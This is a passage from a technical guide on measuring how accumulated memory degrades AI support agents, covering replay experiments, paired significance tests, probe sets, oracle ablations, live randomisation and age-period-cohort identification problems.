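A *replay* reruns recorded tasks on a copy of an agent, with a state and configuration that the operator chooses. Operators can use it to measure a fresh agent's success rate on today's tickets and an aged agent's success rate on the old ones, neither of which ever appears in live records.

### Four combinations of agent and tickets

Suppose the operator of the invented fleet samples tickets from month 1 and month 6 and gives every ticket to both a fresh agent and an aged agent, with the same configuration throughout. The results are:

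| | Month-1 tickets | Month-6 tickets | Difference between months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh agent | 84.0% | 76.0% | −8.0 |
| Aged agent | 80.0% | 71.6% | −8.4 |
| Aged minus fresh | −4.0 | −4.4 | −0.4 |

The fresh agent has no memory to blame, so its 8.0-point loss comes from the tickets. The aged agent does a further 4.4 points worse on the same month-6 tickets, and this is the accumulation effect on current work:

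71.6 − 84.0 = (76.0 − 84.0) + (71.6 − 76.0) = −8.0 − 4.4

Nearly two thirds of the fall therefore comes from harder tickets. Resetting the agents today would raise the success rate to about 76.0%, not 84.0%, but it might fall again as the new memory filled up.

The −0.4 in the corner is the interaction. Memory lowers the agents' scores by 4.0 points on old tickets and 4.4 on new ones, so it does slightly more harm on their current work.

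Adjusting for the mix of routine tickets and disputes had left 6.4 points unexplained, which would all be due to memory only if a fresh agent did as well on each kind of ticket as in month 1. The replay tests that assumption:

| Month-6 tickets | Assumed for a fresh agent | Fresh agent in the replay | Aged agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (60% of tickets) | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| Disputes (40% of tickets) | 60% | 55% | 50% |
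| All | 78.0% | 76.0% | 71.6% |

Disputes had become harder, but the category "dispute" doesn't record this change. Perhaps half of them now involve several invoices, up from a third. This accounts for 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 of the 6.4 points and leaves 4.4 for memory. An operator who attributed all 6.4 points to memory would have overestimated its effect by nearly half.

Two of the four combinations have already occurred in live service, so the operator can use them to check the replay. The replay should reproduce the live figures of 84.0% and 71.6%, apart from chance variation. If the replay gives the aged agent a score of 85% on month-6 tickets, it differs from live service in some important way, and its figures for the other two combinations are suspect too.

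### How to run the replay

The operator starts with a random sample of tickets from each month, including both successes and failures, and restores saved snapshots on copies of the agent. The aged snapshot has to be older than the month-6 tickets, or the memory may already contain notes about them. GitHub (2026) took this precaution when it tested a shared memory for Copilot, its coding assistant, by having agents fill the memory while working on tasks older than the ones in the test.

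Memory should be read-only during the replay. Otherwise the fresh agent stops being fresh after its first ticket, and the results depend on the order of the tickets. Even reading can alter some memories. Zhu and colleagues tested MemoryOS on a copy because its searches change what it stores. The safest approach is to restore the snapshot before every ticket. An agent that normally saves notes as it works can write them to a scratch copy that the software then discards, so the rest of its behaviour stays normal.

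The operator should also check that the agent is actually using the restored memory. In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), a comparison of memory systems, every run that combined GPT-5.5 with a system called Hindsight fell back on a local substitute at least once. The paper treats the result as evidence about that set-up, not about Hindsight itself. It also found that the benefit of memory varied between models, and that no memory system reliably improved Gemini 3.5 Flash. A replay result therefore applies to one configuration, and the operator should repeat the replay after a model upgrade.

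The tools need to run in a sandbox, a closed test environment where refunds and emails have no real effect. The tools should use a copy of the order database as it was when the ticket arrived.

The configuration must match the live one exactly. When Anthropic investigated the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026, an experiment that ran only on its internal servers made one of the bugs harder to reproduce. The company has since said more of its staff will use the exact public version.

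The operator should mix runs of all four combinations in random order over the same hours. If the fresh agent ran on Monday and the aged one on Tuesday, a fault at the provider on Tuesday would look like a memory effect.

The grader shouldn't know which agent wrote each answer, and it can help to grade the two answers side by side. Krishnan, a developer of agent systems, ran customer-support agents with and without memory on the same tickets, keeping the model, instructions and tools the same. The agents with memory needed far fewer tool calls. But when a judge compared pairs of answers and had a preference, it chose the agent without memory 74.5% to 80.7% of the time, a difference that hadn't shown up when each answer was scored separately. Krishnan attributes it to tone, because agents without memory stayed more apologetic and accommodating. Each experiment had only three paired sessions.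 A politer answer also isn't necessarily more correct, so the operator should record correctness separately from preference.

### Old tickets the agent may remember

By month 6, an aged agent may have notes about the month-1 tickets that the operator wants to rerun. If a note contains the solution, the agent will look better on old work than it is. Zhang and colleagues' puzzle-solving agents, for instance, still solved exact repeats after their memory had made them worse at simple variations.

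The remedy is to use held-out tasks of the same kind. From the first day, the operator can pick a random 2% of tickets and switch off memory writing while agents handle them, though the agents can still read their notes. This gives a fair sample of month-1 work that isn't in any agent's memory.

If nobody did this in month 1, the operator can use tickets from agents that don't share a memory store with the agent under test, or have people rewrite old tickets with new names, products and amounts. In either case, it is worth searching the aged snapshot for the order numbers and customers in those tickets.

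The held-out tickets should contain about the same mixture of familiar and unfamiliar problems as live work, because memory may help more with familiar ones. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, tested several memory methods on Minecraft crafting tasks. One method, ReasoningBank, raised the success rate by 12.4 points when the item to craft had also appeared in the earlier tasks, and by 5.0 points when it hadn't. The other methods didn't show a consistent gap, and each method had only three trials, so chance could have strongly affected the results.

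Old tickets raise another difficulty if the rules have changed. Suppose a company raised its refund limit from $50 to $100 in month 4. An aged agent with correct, up-to-date notes will offer $100 on a month-1 ticket, and a grader who applies the old rule will mark it wrong. To avoid this, the operator can run both agents under today's rules and update the expected answers. (The invented fleet doesn't have this problem, because its environment hasn't changed.)

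### Failures that happen without any memory

Agents often fail at a task they solved the day before. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on a larger scale. They ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each agent's best and worst success rates across the ten repetitions differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. Small differences in how the servers calculate can change a word early in a run, and the agent may then take a different approach to the whole task. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over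 five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 15.5% every time.

This is a particular problem for an operator who checks for memory damage by rerunning tickets the agent once solved. Some of those successes were lucky, so a few of the reruns will fail regardless of what the memory contains.

Lee and colleagues measured how often. They ran each task three times without memory and took the majority result as the reference, B, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. They then ran the task with memory, giving a result M, and defined two rates:

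Gain = P(M = 1 | B = 0)

Regression = P(M = 0 | B = 1)

Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent solves with memory. Regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it fails with memory. To find out how much of each rate was due to chance, the team ran the agent three more times without memory and scored those runs the same way. On average over eight sets of tasks, 9.7% of the results on previously solved tasks in these runs were failures.

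The paper's own memory system, WikiTrace, links every stored lesson to the record of the task it came from. Its Regression was 4.5%, well below the rate for rerunning the agent, which suggests that this memory made the agent more consistent rather than damaging its performance.

Suppose a fresh agent in the invented fleet solves 420 of 500 month-1 tickets, and that 9.7% of those successes would fail on a second run. That is about 41 tickets. Since the fresh agent should score about 84.0% again, roughly 41 of the 80 original failures should turn into successes. The comparison with an aged agent might look like this:

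| Second run of the 500 tickets | Solved before, now failed | Failed before, now solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh agent again | 41 | 41 | 84.0% |
| Aged agent | 58 | 38 | 80.0% |

An operator who looked only at the aged agent would count 58 failures on tickets that had worked before, only 17 more than chance would produce. Those 17 extra failures and 3 fewer recoveries make up the loss due to memory, which is 20 tickets, or 4.0 points.

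Lee and colleagues also examined 355 cases in which an agent had solved a task in all three runs without memory and then failed it with memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found the first step where they parted, and looked for a stored item that explained the difference:

| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The stored item was wrong | 70 |
| The item was right but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
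| The agent misused a suitable item | 45 |
| The agent followed one item and missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

In one case from the first group, the agent stopped a household task too early because it followed a stored rule that the task was complete once an object lay beside a lit lamp. The task actually required the agent to be holding the object.

The 171 cases with no link to memory are nearly half the total, even though the team had chosen tasks that the agent seemed to solve reliably. Some of these cases may not be chance failures, because the judge attributed a failure to memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to a stored item or its actions followed one, and a memory could influence the agent without doing either.

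### How many tickets the comparison needs

Because both agents handle the same tickets, the operator can ignore those on which they agree. Suppose the replay uses 1,000 tickets from month 6:

| | Aged agent solves it | Aged agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh agent solves it | 638 | 122 |
| Fresh agent fails | 78 | 162 |

The fresh agent solves 760 and the aged agent 716, a difference of 4.4 points. They disagree on 200 tickets, or 20%. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, asks whether a split of 122 to 78 could easily arise by chance:

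z = (122 − 78) / √(122 + 78) = 3.1

This gives a p-value of about 0.002. The 95% confidence interval for the accumulation effect runs from −7.2 to −1.6 points. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional version of the test needs considerably more pairs than the ordinary one, so it is a poor choice when every pair costs money.

To plan the size of a replay, let d be the share of tickets on which the agents disagree and δ the difference the operator wants to detect. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the number of pairs is

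n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

Medical researchers use this formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. With d = 0.20 and δ = 0.044, it gives 808 pairs. The operator needs about 400 pairs if the agents disagree on 10% of tickets, and about 1,210 if they disagree on 30%. With two unpaired samples, the operator would need about 1,560 tickets for each agent.

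A disagreement rate of 20% is plausible here. In the 500-ticket example, two runs of the same fresh agent disagreed on 82 tickets (16%), while the fresh and aged agents disagreed on 96 (19%).

Detecting a large effect takes far fewer pairs. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compared an agent that worked from a raw transcript with one that also kept its own status list. Their success rates were 38% and 70%, and 128 paired episodes were more than enough to detect the difference.

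To detect a true interaction of −0.4 points, the operator would need nearly 200,000 tickets from each month, so in practice they should treat it as too small to measure. Pairing doesn't help with the 8.0-point effect of the tickets, because the two months have different tickets. With 1,000 tickets from each month, that estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

These calculations assume that tickets are independent, but tickets handled by one aged agent share a memory. If the operator takes m tickets from each agent, and the differences between fresh and aged results have a correlation of ρ within an agent, the required number grows by a factor of

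1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 tickets per agent and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the required number of pairs from 808 to about 1,580. With 10 tickets per agent, about 1,170 pairs are enough. Testing many agents on a few tickets each is therefore better than testing a few agents on many.

Testing a single aged agent, however thoroughly, reveals little about the fleet, because six months of work could have produced many different memories. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in a 2018 experiment by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared one score from each of two identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons, when the rate should have been at most 5%.

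Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running every task several times. Repeated runs are necessary to judge a single ticket or measure the rerun baseline. But to estimate an average effect, running 800 different tickets once is more informative than running 400 twice, if the operator has enough tickets.

### A fixed set of probes

The replay takes less work if it uses a small set of test tasks, or *probes*, with known answers. The operator gives the same probes to a copy of the agent every week or month, and a program marks the answers. Since the probes don't change, a falling score can't come from input drift. It could still come from a configuration change or a fault at the provider, so a fresh agent should answer the same probes on the same day.

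Small probe sets can reliably detect only large effects. If the fresh and aged agents disagree on 20% of probes, a set of 50 would reliably detect a difference of about 17 points between them, but would usually miss the 4.4-point difference in the invented fleet.

Probes also become outdated. Some have answers that change, like the current refund limit, so the answer key must change too. In AgingBench, the correct answer to "What is my current coworking space?" is ZenCubicle at session 8 and OrbitHaven at session 200, and the benchmark computes the correct answer for each date. It pairs such questions with controls whose answers never change, to distinguish a failure to update a fact from a general loss of memory. Other probes become unrepresentative. A set from month 1 contains few disputes and can't reveal bad notes about a product the company launched in month 4. The operator can add new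 probes every month but should keep the old ones and report the two groups separately.

If the operator sends probes to the live agent, it may also store the questions with its own answers, right or wrong, and find them again the following month. Running probes only on a copy prevents this. The operator should also keep the answer key out of any folder or ticket archive that the agent can search.

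Direct questions make an agent's memory look more reliable than it is. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on requests that depended on a fact, such as drafting the email to the nutritionist, than on plain questions about the same fact. This gap appeared in every memory system they tested, from the earliest sessions. A plain question names the fact the agent needs, but to handle a request, the agent has to realise that it should look something up and then choose good search terms. For a support fleet, "What is the refund limit?" is therefore a weaker test of memory than a complaint from a customer who wants $80 back.

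### Finding the faulty step in the memory

If the replay implicates accumulated state, the operator still has to decide what to repair. The agent may never have stored the right information, may have failed to find it, or may have found it and used it badly. Zhu and colleagues separate these possibilities by replacing parts of the memory with an *oracle*, a stand-in that does its part perfectly because the experimenter already knows the answer. Suppose an agent at another company gets these results on tickets that depend on a stored fact:

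| Condition | What the model receives | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Whatever the agent's own search returns | 70% |
| Perfect search | The relevant notes from the agent's own store | 82% |
| Perfect record | The original messages that contained the facts | 95% |

The differences between the conditions then point to the faulty step:

retrieval error = 82 − 70 = 12 points

writing error = 95 − 82 = 13 points

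use error = 100 − 95 = 5 points

In both oracle conditions, the model also receives the competing facts, such as another customer's plan, with no indication of which facts apply, so that it still has to select the right ones.

An example from AgingBench shows why this matters for repairs. A simulated user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank. Another person, Alex, uses CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. When the user asked at session 50 which banking service their own app integrates with, six of seven memory systems wrongly answered StarlingBank.

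For three of the six, including Naive RAG, a perfect search fixed the answer. Naive RAG's own search had returned both banks but not the messages explaining that CoinWatch was Alex's. The other three needed the original messages. One of them, Mem0, had stored both apps but no note connecting ZephyrBank to PennyTrack, so a better search could not have helped. An operator who saw only the wrong answers would not have known that the two groups needed different repairs.

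Zhu and colleagues present the method as a guide to the most likely fault, not an exact division of causes. It understates use errors because the oracle gives the model only relevant material. In tests with Mem0 at session 50, the model failed on 2% of questions when it saw only the relevant messages, and on 20% when the team mixed those messages into Mem0's own search results.

The oracle conditions are designed for missing or confused facts and are less suited to a false lesson, such as a rule that every refund needs a manager's approval. To test for a false lesson, the operator can delete the suspect note from a copy of the memory and rerun the tickets on which the agent retrieved it, including those it solved as well as those it failed. The operator should also rerun the same tickets with the note still in place, because some failures will disappear by chance.

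### What a replay can't reproduce

A recorded customer can't answer new questions, but the operator can have a language model play the customer, using the facts in the original ticket. Lee and colleagues used a retail test with a simulated customer and an order database. Agents without memory passed 86.8% of its tasks, while pass rates across five kinds of memory ranged from 82.5% to 88.2%. But a simulated customer may be more patient than a real one, or volunteer details that a real one would forget. If the aged agent's main fault is annoying people with needless questions, a patient simulation could hide it.

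The operator can leave out tickets that depend on outside systems that have since changed, such as a courier's tracking page, but the result then applies only to the remaining tickets.

Timing can matter in a replay too. One of the Claude Code bugs began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. A replay that runs each ticket without pauses would never trigger it, but real customers often take long breaks partway through a conversation.

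### Sending live tickets to fresh agents

The operator can avoid many of these problems by sending a random share of live tickets to fresh agents. Those agents deal with real customers and current websites, and the pauses occur naturally. Random assignment makes the two groups of tickets alike on average, even in kinds of difficulty nobody has recorded.

GitHub ran live tests of this kind on Copilot. Developers merged 90% of the code changes proposed by its coding agent when it had memory, and 83% when it didn't. For its code reviewer, 77% of feedback was positive with memory and 75% without. GitHub reports that both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. These results show a benefit from memory in real work, but they provide little evidence about ageing, since the memory was a new feature and GitHub doesn't report how the benefit changed as the memory filled. The agents also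 checked each stored fact against the current code before using it, a safeguard that many support agents lack.

To use this method in the hypothetical fleet, the software would assign each customer at random to the old or fresh group when their first ticket arrives, before any agent reads it. Assigning by customer instead of by ticket keeps follow-up questions in the same group as the first one. The software must also clear the fresh group's memory after every case, or those agents will start to accumulate state too.

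The method needs more tickets than a replay because no ticket goes to both agents. If 10% of tickets go to fresh agents, detecting a 4.4-point difference takes about 830 tickets in the fresh group and 7,470 in the other, before allowing for clustering.

It also covers only half of the two-by-two table. In month 6 it would show that fresh agents resolve 76.0% of current tickets and aged agents 71.6%, but it would leave out month-1 tickets, which customers no longer send. An operator who keeps a fresh group running from the first month can track both groups' resolution rates, and the gap between them in each month is the accumulation effect. The fresh group's decline from 84.0% to 76.0% reflects everything that affects agents without memory, including harder tickets, new rules and changes by the provider.

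Some tickets shouldn't be randomly assigned to fresh or aged agents. If an agent's notes contain a customer's fraud warning or medical need, a fresh agent could do real harm by not knowing about it. The operator can keep those customers with the aged agents and exclude them from both groups' results. The measured effect will then apply only to the remaining customers.

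## Comparing agents that started at different times

An operator who saved no snapshots and kept no fresh agents has only the fleet's ordinary records. These can still help, because few companies start all their agents on the same day. In June, agents that started in January may be working beside agents that started a week earlier. If the January agents do worse on June's tickets, their memory could be the reason, but they may also have started on an older model.

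### Why the records don't give the rate of ageing

A *start cohort* is the group of agents that began work in the same period. Let e be the month in which a cohort started and t the calendar month. Tenure, s, counts the first month as 1, so

s = t − e + 1

A simple model of the average success rate of cohort e in month t is

μ(e, t) = a(t) + g(e) + h(s)

The *period effect*, a(t), covers anything that affects all agents at the same time, such as harder tickets. The *cohort effect*, g(e), covers lasting differences between cohorts, such as the model version they started on. The *tenure curve*, h(s), is the effect of time in service. By convention, h(1) = 0 and g(e₀) = 0, where e₀ is a chosen reference cohort.

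Suppose a company starts agents in three successive months and records these success rates:

| Started in | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 90% | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| Month 2 | | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| Month 3 | | | 90% | 89% |

Two explanations fit the scores in every cell. Agents could be losing one point per month of tenure, or the tickets could be lowering every agent's score by one more point each month while each cohort starts one point better than the last. For the third cohort in month 4, the first explanation gives 90 − 1 = 89, and the second gives 90 − 3 + 2 = 89. A reset would help only if the first explanation is correct.

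The same thing happens with any set of records. Take any number m, add m(s − 1) to h(s), add m(e − e₀) to g(e), and subtract m(t − e₀) from a(t). The predicted success rate changes by

m(s − 1) + m(e − e₀) − m(t − e₀) = m(s − 1 + e − t) = 0

because s − 1 equals t − e. Both conventions still hold, so every value of m fits the records equally well. In the table, m = 1 turns the first explanation into the second.

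A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it exactly, given the stated assumptions. The slope of the tenure curve is not identified here. Demographers face the same problem because a person's age is the current year minus the year of birth. They call it the age-period-cohort problem.

### Bends in the tenure curve

The records do show how the curve bends. Suppose the first cohort trails the second by 1 point in month 2 and by 4 points in month 3. Any permanent difference between the cohorts is in both gaps, and the tickets are the same for both cohorts within each month, so subtracting one gap from the other leaves only tenure:

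[μ(1, 3) − μ(2, 3)] − [μ(1, 2) − μ(2, 2)] = [h(3) − h(2)] − [h(2) − h(1)]

The result is −3, so the step from the second to the third month of tenure is 3 points worse than the step from the first to the second, regardless of how the tickets changed.

That may not be enough to decide on a repair. These three tenure curves all bend downwards by 3 points a month, so the same records fit all of them:

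| Month of tenure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory helps, then hurts | 0 | +2 | +1 | −3 |
| Memory never helps | 0 | 0 | −3 | −9 |
| Memory always helps | 0 | +6 | +9 | +9 |

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, scores often rose at first and then fell as agents stored more lessons. Fleet records alone can't show whether or when such a peak occurred. They can show a sudden break, for instance if every cohort's scores drop sharply in its fourth month because the memory store fills up then.

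### How launch dates affect what the operator can learn

Survey researchers face the same algebraic problem when they interview people repeatedly, because earlier interviews may change later answers. This effect is called panel conditioning. In *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models*, Okubo (2026) works out exactly which features of the effect a survey can identify. Okubo's theorems are about people answering questions, so applying them to agents is an inference. It is a fairly safe one wherever the additive model describes the fleet, since the proofs use only the model and the pattern of start dates.

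If a company launches agents at regular intervals, its records can't distinguish a tenure effect that repeats at that interval from a calendar effect that does the same. For example, if agents start every three months, in months 1, 4, 7 and so on, then all the agents at work in month 8 are in their second, fifth or eighth month of tenure. Any pattern that repeats every three months of tenure therefore also repeats every three calendar months. If performance drops every third month, the cause could be that agents condense their notes every third month and do badly just afterwards, or that customers send more billing disputes at the end of each quarter.

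In general, launches every d months leave at least d separate ambiguities if the operator follows some cohort for d + 1 months in a row. One is the slope and the other d − 1 are repeating patterns. Even the bends from one month to the next then cannot be recovered. Only bends measured at intervals of d months can, such as h(7) − 2h(4) + h(1) for quarterly launches. Okubo's example is a Japanese survey that recruited people at waves 1, 5 and 13. All the gaps are multiples of four, so the survey has four ambiguities however many people it interviews.

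Irregular launches avoid this only if the operator follows the last cohort for long enough. If cohorts start in months 1, 4 and 8 and records end in month 8, three ambiguities remain, even though the gaps between starts have no common factor. By Okubo's formula, continuing the records to month 10 would leave only the slope ambiguous. Starting two cohorts in adjacent months gives the same result sooner.

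### Effects of time and effects of experience

Tenure and dose usually grow together. Okubo shows that interruptions can partly separate them. The Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to measure unemployment, interviews a household monthly for four months, pauses for eight, and then interviews it monthly for four more. One month passes between the first and second interviews, and nine between the fourth and fifth.

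Let τ(k) be the effect of having reached the kth interview, and calculate

D = [τ(5) − τ(4)] − 9[τ(2) − τ(1)]

If answers shift by a constant b per month, D is 9b − 9b = 0. If they shift by a constant c per interview, D is c − 9c = −8c. D is identified if at least ten consecutive monthly cohorts enter and the survey covers all their interviews. The data can therefore reveal a steady effect per interview but not a steady effect per month. If the interviews were evenly spaced, the data could reveal neither effect.

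The equivalent for agents might be two months of work, two months switched off and two more months of work. Suppose an agent loses one point for each month it works. Its third working month comes three calendar months after its second, so the matching contrast is −1 − 3 × (−1) = +2. If it loses one point every calendar month, including those when it is switched off, the contrast is −3 − 3 × (−1) = 0. Okubo's condition would require launches in at least four consecutive months. Alternating one month on and one month off would fail because the working months would again be evenly spaced.

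This comparison can separate two constant rates of change, but not two curves of arbitrary shape. If the agents share a schedule in which, for example, the third working month always falls in an agent's fifth calendar month, any curve over working months can be rewritten as a curve over calendar months, and vice versa.

Operators of software have a simpler option, which is to send twice as many tickets to a random half of each cohort, choosing the tickets at random too. After six months, the two halves of a cohort have the same start date, tenure and kinds of tickets, but one has stored about twice as much experience. The difference in their success rates is the effect of the extra experience, including its slope.

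Two mistakes with the records can make this comparison misleading. The first is to average success by tenure across all months, as a dashboard might. Okubo shows that such averages still contain differences between cohorts, so the operator needs the full table of cohorts by months. The second is to measure agents differently at different tenures. In 1968 and 1969, the Current Population Survey asked some people extra questions about work only in their first and fifth interviews. Its index of reported unemployment fell by about 15% between the first and second interviews and rose only between the fourth and fifth. Similarly, if a company checks agents' answers more strictly in their first month, the agents will seem to improve in their second.

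### Assumptions that restore the slope

If the operator assumes that ageing stops at some point, that assumption determines the slope, m. Suppose a fitted tenure curve has values of 0, −2, −3, −3.5, −4 and −4.5 over six months. If the true curve is flat from the third month, then m must be +0.5, and the corrected curve is 0, −1.5, −2, −2, −2 and −2.

A bend in the curve after the third month would contradict this assumption, but a straight line wouldn't confirm it, because an agent that keeps losing half a point every month would produce the same straight line as one that has stopped changing. A full memory store isn't a good reason to assume a plateau, because an agent can keep rewriting its notes without adding any.

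**Negative controls** are measurements that tenure can't have affected. In the Japanese survey, new participants answer 23 questions about their childhood, only in their first interview. No earlier interview could have influenced the answers, so differences between cohorts reflect who joined.

For agents, the counterpart would be a fixed set of test tasks that every agent attempts on its first day, before it has stored anything. Suppose the month-6 cohort scores 2 points higher on these tasks than the month-1 cohort, a gain of 0.4 points for each month later that a cohort launches. If the operator had assumed equal cohorts and fitted a tenure slope of −1.0, the corrected slope would be −0.6, because part of the gap between old and new agents comes from the new ones starting out better.

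This assumes that an advantage on the test tasks carries over fully to live tickets. If only half of it carries over, the slope is −0.8, and if it is 50% larger on live tickets, the slope is −0.4. Okubo recommends reporting such a range. Negative controls also don't remove the repeating patterns that regular launches create.

A limit on how fast cohorts change is often easier to defend than an exact rate. Suppose the operator assumes equal cohorts and fits a tenure slope of −1 point per month. If cohorts might improve or worsen by up to 0.3 points per month of launch date, the cohort slope m lies between −0.3 and +0.3, and the tenure slope lies between −1.3 and −0.7. The loss from month 1 to month 6 of tenure is then between 3.5 and 6.5 points.

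More generally, if the fitted changes between successive cohorts range from d_min to d_max per month and the limit is M, then

−M − d_min ≤ m ≤ M − d_max

With fitted changes between −0.1 and +0.2 and a limit of 0.3, m lies between −0.2 and +0.1, so the tenure slope is between −1.2 and −0.9. If the fitted changes differ by more than 0.6, no value of m satisfies the limit, and the operator has to abandon that limit. Reporting the limit at which the conclusion would fail also helps. In the first example, cohorts would have to improve by one point per month before the loss from tenure could be zero.

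Assuming that cohorts change smoothly doesn't help, because an improvement of five points with every launch is smooth and would still alter the tenure slope by five points a month.

Another option is to **measure the steps through which tenure affects the outcome**. *An assessment and extension of the mechanism-based approach* (Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues, 2017) examines a method that works if researchers have measured every intermediate step between one of the three time variables and the outcome. An operator can save an agent's entire memory, which demographers can't do with a person. But the regression would need a few numbers that describe everything relevant in that memory, such as the count of outdated refund notes. A harmful note that those numbers missed would violate the assumption that every step was measured.

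### Bounds from signs and shapes

Some assumptions are too weak to give a single answer but still rule out many. *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) starts from the fact that certain sums of slopes are identified even though the separate slopes aren't.

Their arithmetic also works for total changes. Imagine a company whose month-1 agents fall from 84.0% to 71.6% by month 6, while agents that start in month 6 resolve 76.0% of their tickets in their first month. These are the invented fleet's figures, but this company gave every cohort whatever model version was current. Let A, G and H be the changes between months 1 and 6 in the period, cohort and tenure effects. Then

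A + H = 71.6 − 84.0 = −12.4

A + G = 76.0 − 84.0 = −8.0

H − G = 71.6 − 76.0 = −4.4

The third equation follows from the other two, so there are only two equations for three unknowns. Each extra assumption narrows the range:

| Assumption | Period, A | Cohort, G | Tenure, H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | any value | any value | any value |
| Conditions got no easier and tenure didn't help | −12.4 to 0 | −8.0 to +4.4 | −12.4 to 0 |
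| The same, and later cohorts are no worse | −12.4 to −8.0 | 0 to +4.4 | −4.4 to 0 |
| Cohorts are identical | −8.0 | 0 | −4.4 |

Under the assumptions in the third row, memory accounts for at most 4.4 of the 12.4 points. That could be enough to decide against an expensive rebuild of the memory system. Some assumptions will conflict with the records. For example, because H − G is negative, tenure can't have helped if later cohorts are no better than earlier ones.

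The bends can narrow the range further. Of the three curves that fit the same records, the first is impossible if the operator is sure that an extra month of memory never helps, because it rises by 2 points in the second month. The slope must be at least 2 points a month lower, so the mildest possible curve is 0, 0, −3, −9, and the harm by month 4 is at least 9 points. But a lucky second month could produce the same bend and exaggerate the harm. Fosse and Winship suggest smoothing the curve first if noise is a concern.

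### Identical copies of an agent

An operator can start all agents the same way, which demographers can't do with people born in 1950 and 1980. If every new agent has the same configuration and an empty memory, and the software assigns each month's tickets at random, then g(e) is constant by design. This removes the ambiguity, because any nonzero m would give the cohorts different starting points.

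The gap between old and new agents in the same month is then the effect of tenure. Suppose the operator of the invented fleet had also started a group of identical agents every month. In month 6, the groups might look like this:

| Month started | Tenure | Success in month 6 | Difference from new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 76.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 76.8% | +0.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 76.6% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 75.4% | −0.6 |
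| 2 | 5 | 73.6% | −2.4 |
| 1 | 6 | 71.6% | −4.4 |

The oldest agents are 4.4 points behind, the same accumulation effect measured in the replay on month-6 tickets. One month of live work also gives the operator the whole tenure curve, which shows that memory helps a little before it starts to hurt.

The small early benefit would be hard to establish, though. Detecting a 0.8-point gap with 80% power takes about 44,000 tickets per group, compared with 1,560 for the 4.4-point gap. As in a replay, each group also needs several agents.

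The copies have to be identical. A new agent isn't fresh if it reads a memory store that older agents have filled or starts with a summary of their notes. Random assignment can also fail, for example if returning customers always go back to the agent they know. If the company shuts down its worst agents, the old ones that remain will look better than old agents in general.

### Pinned and rolling model versions

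The way a company installs updates determines whether they appear as cohort effects or period effects. Suppose a fleet otherwise identical to the invented one can use a new model version from month 4, and the new version raises success by 3.0 points regardless of memory. In month 6, the company would see:

| Update policy | Started in month 1 | Started in month 6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 71.6% | 76.0% | −4.4 |
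| Only agents started from month 4 get it | 71.6% | 79.0% | −7.4 |
| All agents get it in month 4 | 74.6% | 79.0% | −4.4 |

If each agent keeps the version it started with, the update becomes part of g(e). The gap between old and new agents then includes the update's 3.0 points, and an operator who attributes the whole gap to memory will overestimate the harm by more than two thirds. If all agents move to the new version on the same day, the update becomes part of a(t). The update then drops out of the gap but is mixed with changes in the tickets. The month-1 cohort falls by only 9.4 points, which makes the new tickets look easier than they are.

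Rolling updates can also interact with memory, as the model swaps in AgingBench showed. An update that damages existing notes would widen the gap between old and new agents, even if every agent got it on the same day.

A company that pins versions can separate the two causes by continuing to start a few agents on the old version for as long as the provider offers it. In the second row of the table, fresh agents on the old version would resolve 76.0% of month-6 tickets. Comparing them with the month-1 agents would give the memory effect, and comparing them with new agents on the new version would give the effect of the update.

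### Measuring other changes in an ageing fleet

Sometimes the operator doesn't need to know the rate of ageing. Suppose a company gives some agents a new search tool in month 3 and others in month 5, and wants to know whether the tool helps. A common method is a regression that gives each agent and each month its own level.

Okubo proves that this regression removes any linear effect of tenure, because an agent's tenure is the calendar month minus a fixed start date, and the levels for months and agents absorb both. Only nonlinear effects of tenure can bias the estimate. Those effects can be estimated from the data, so the operator can usually correct for them by adding an indicator for each month of tenure.

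The correction fails if the company gives every agent the tool in its fourth month. The tool's introduction and the fourth month of tenure then always coincide, so no regression on those records can separate the tool's effect from a change in the tenure curve at that point. Statistical software may still print an estimate, but it depends on which variable the software dropped. The company can avoid this by varying the tenure at which agents get the tool.

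### The dispute over automatic solutions

Several statistical methods produce separate age, period and cohort effects without requiring the researcher to supply an assumption. The most disputed is the *intrinsic estimator*, which chooses, from the solutions that fit the data equally well, the one whose effects have the smallest sum of squares. Yang, Schulhofer-Wohl, Fu and Land described its properties and reported tests on real and simulated data in *The intrinsic estimator for age-period-cohort analysis* (2008). In a reply to critics, *Playing with the Rules and Making Misleading Statements* (2016), its defenders said they had proposed it as a robust, general-purpose tool.

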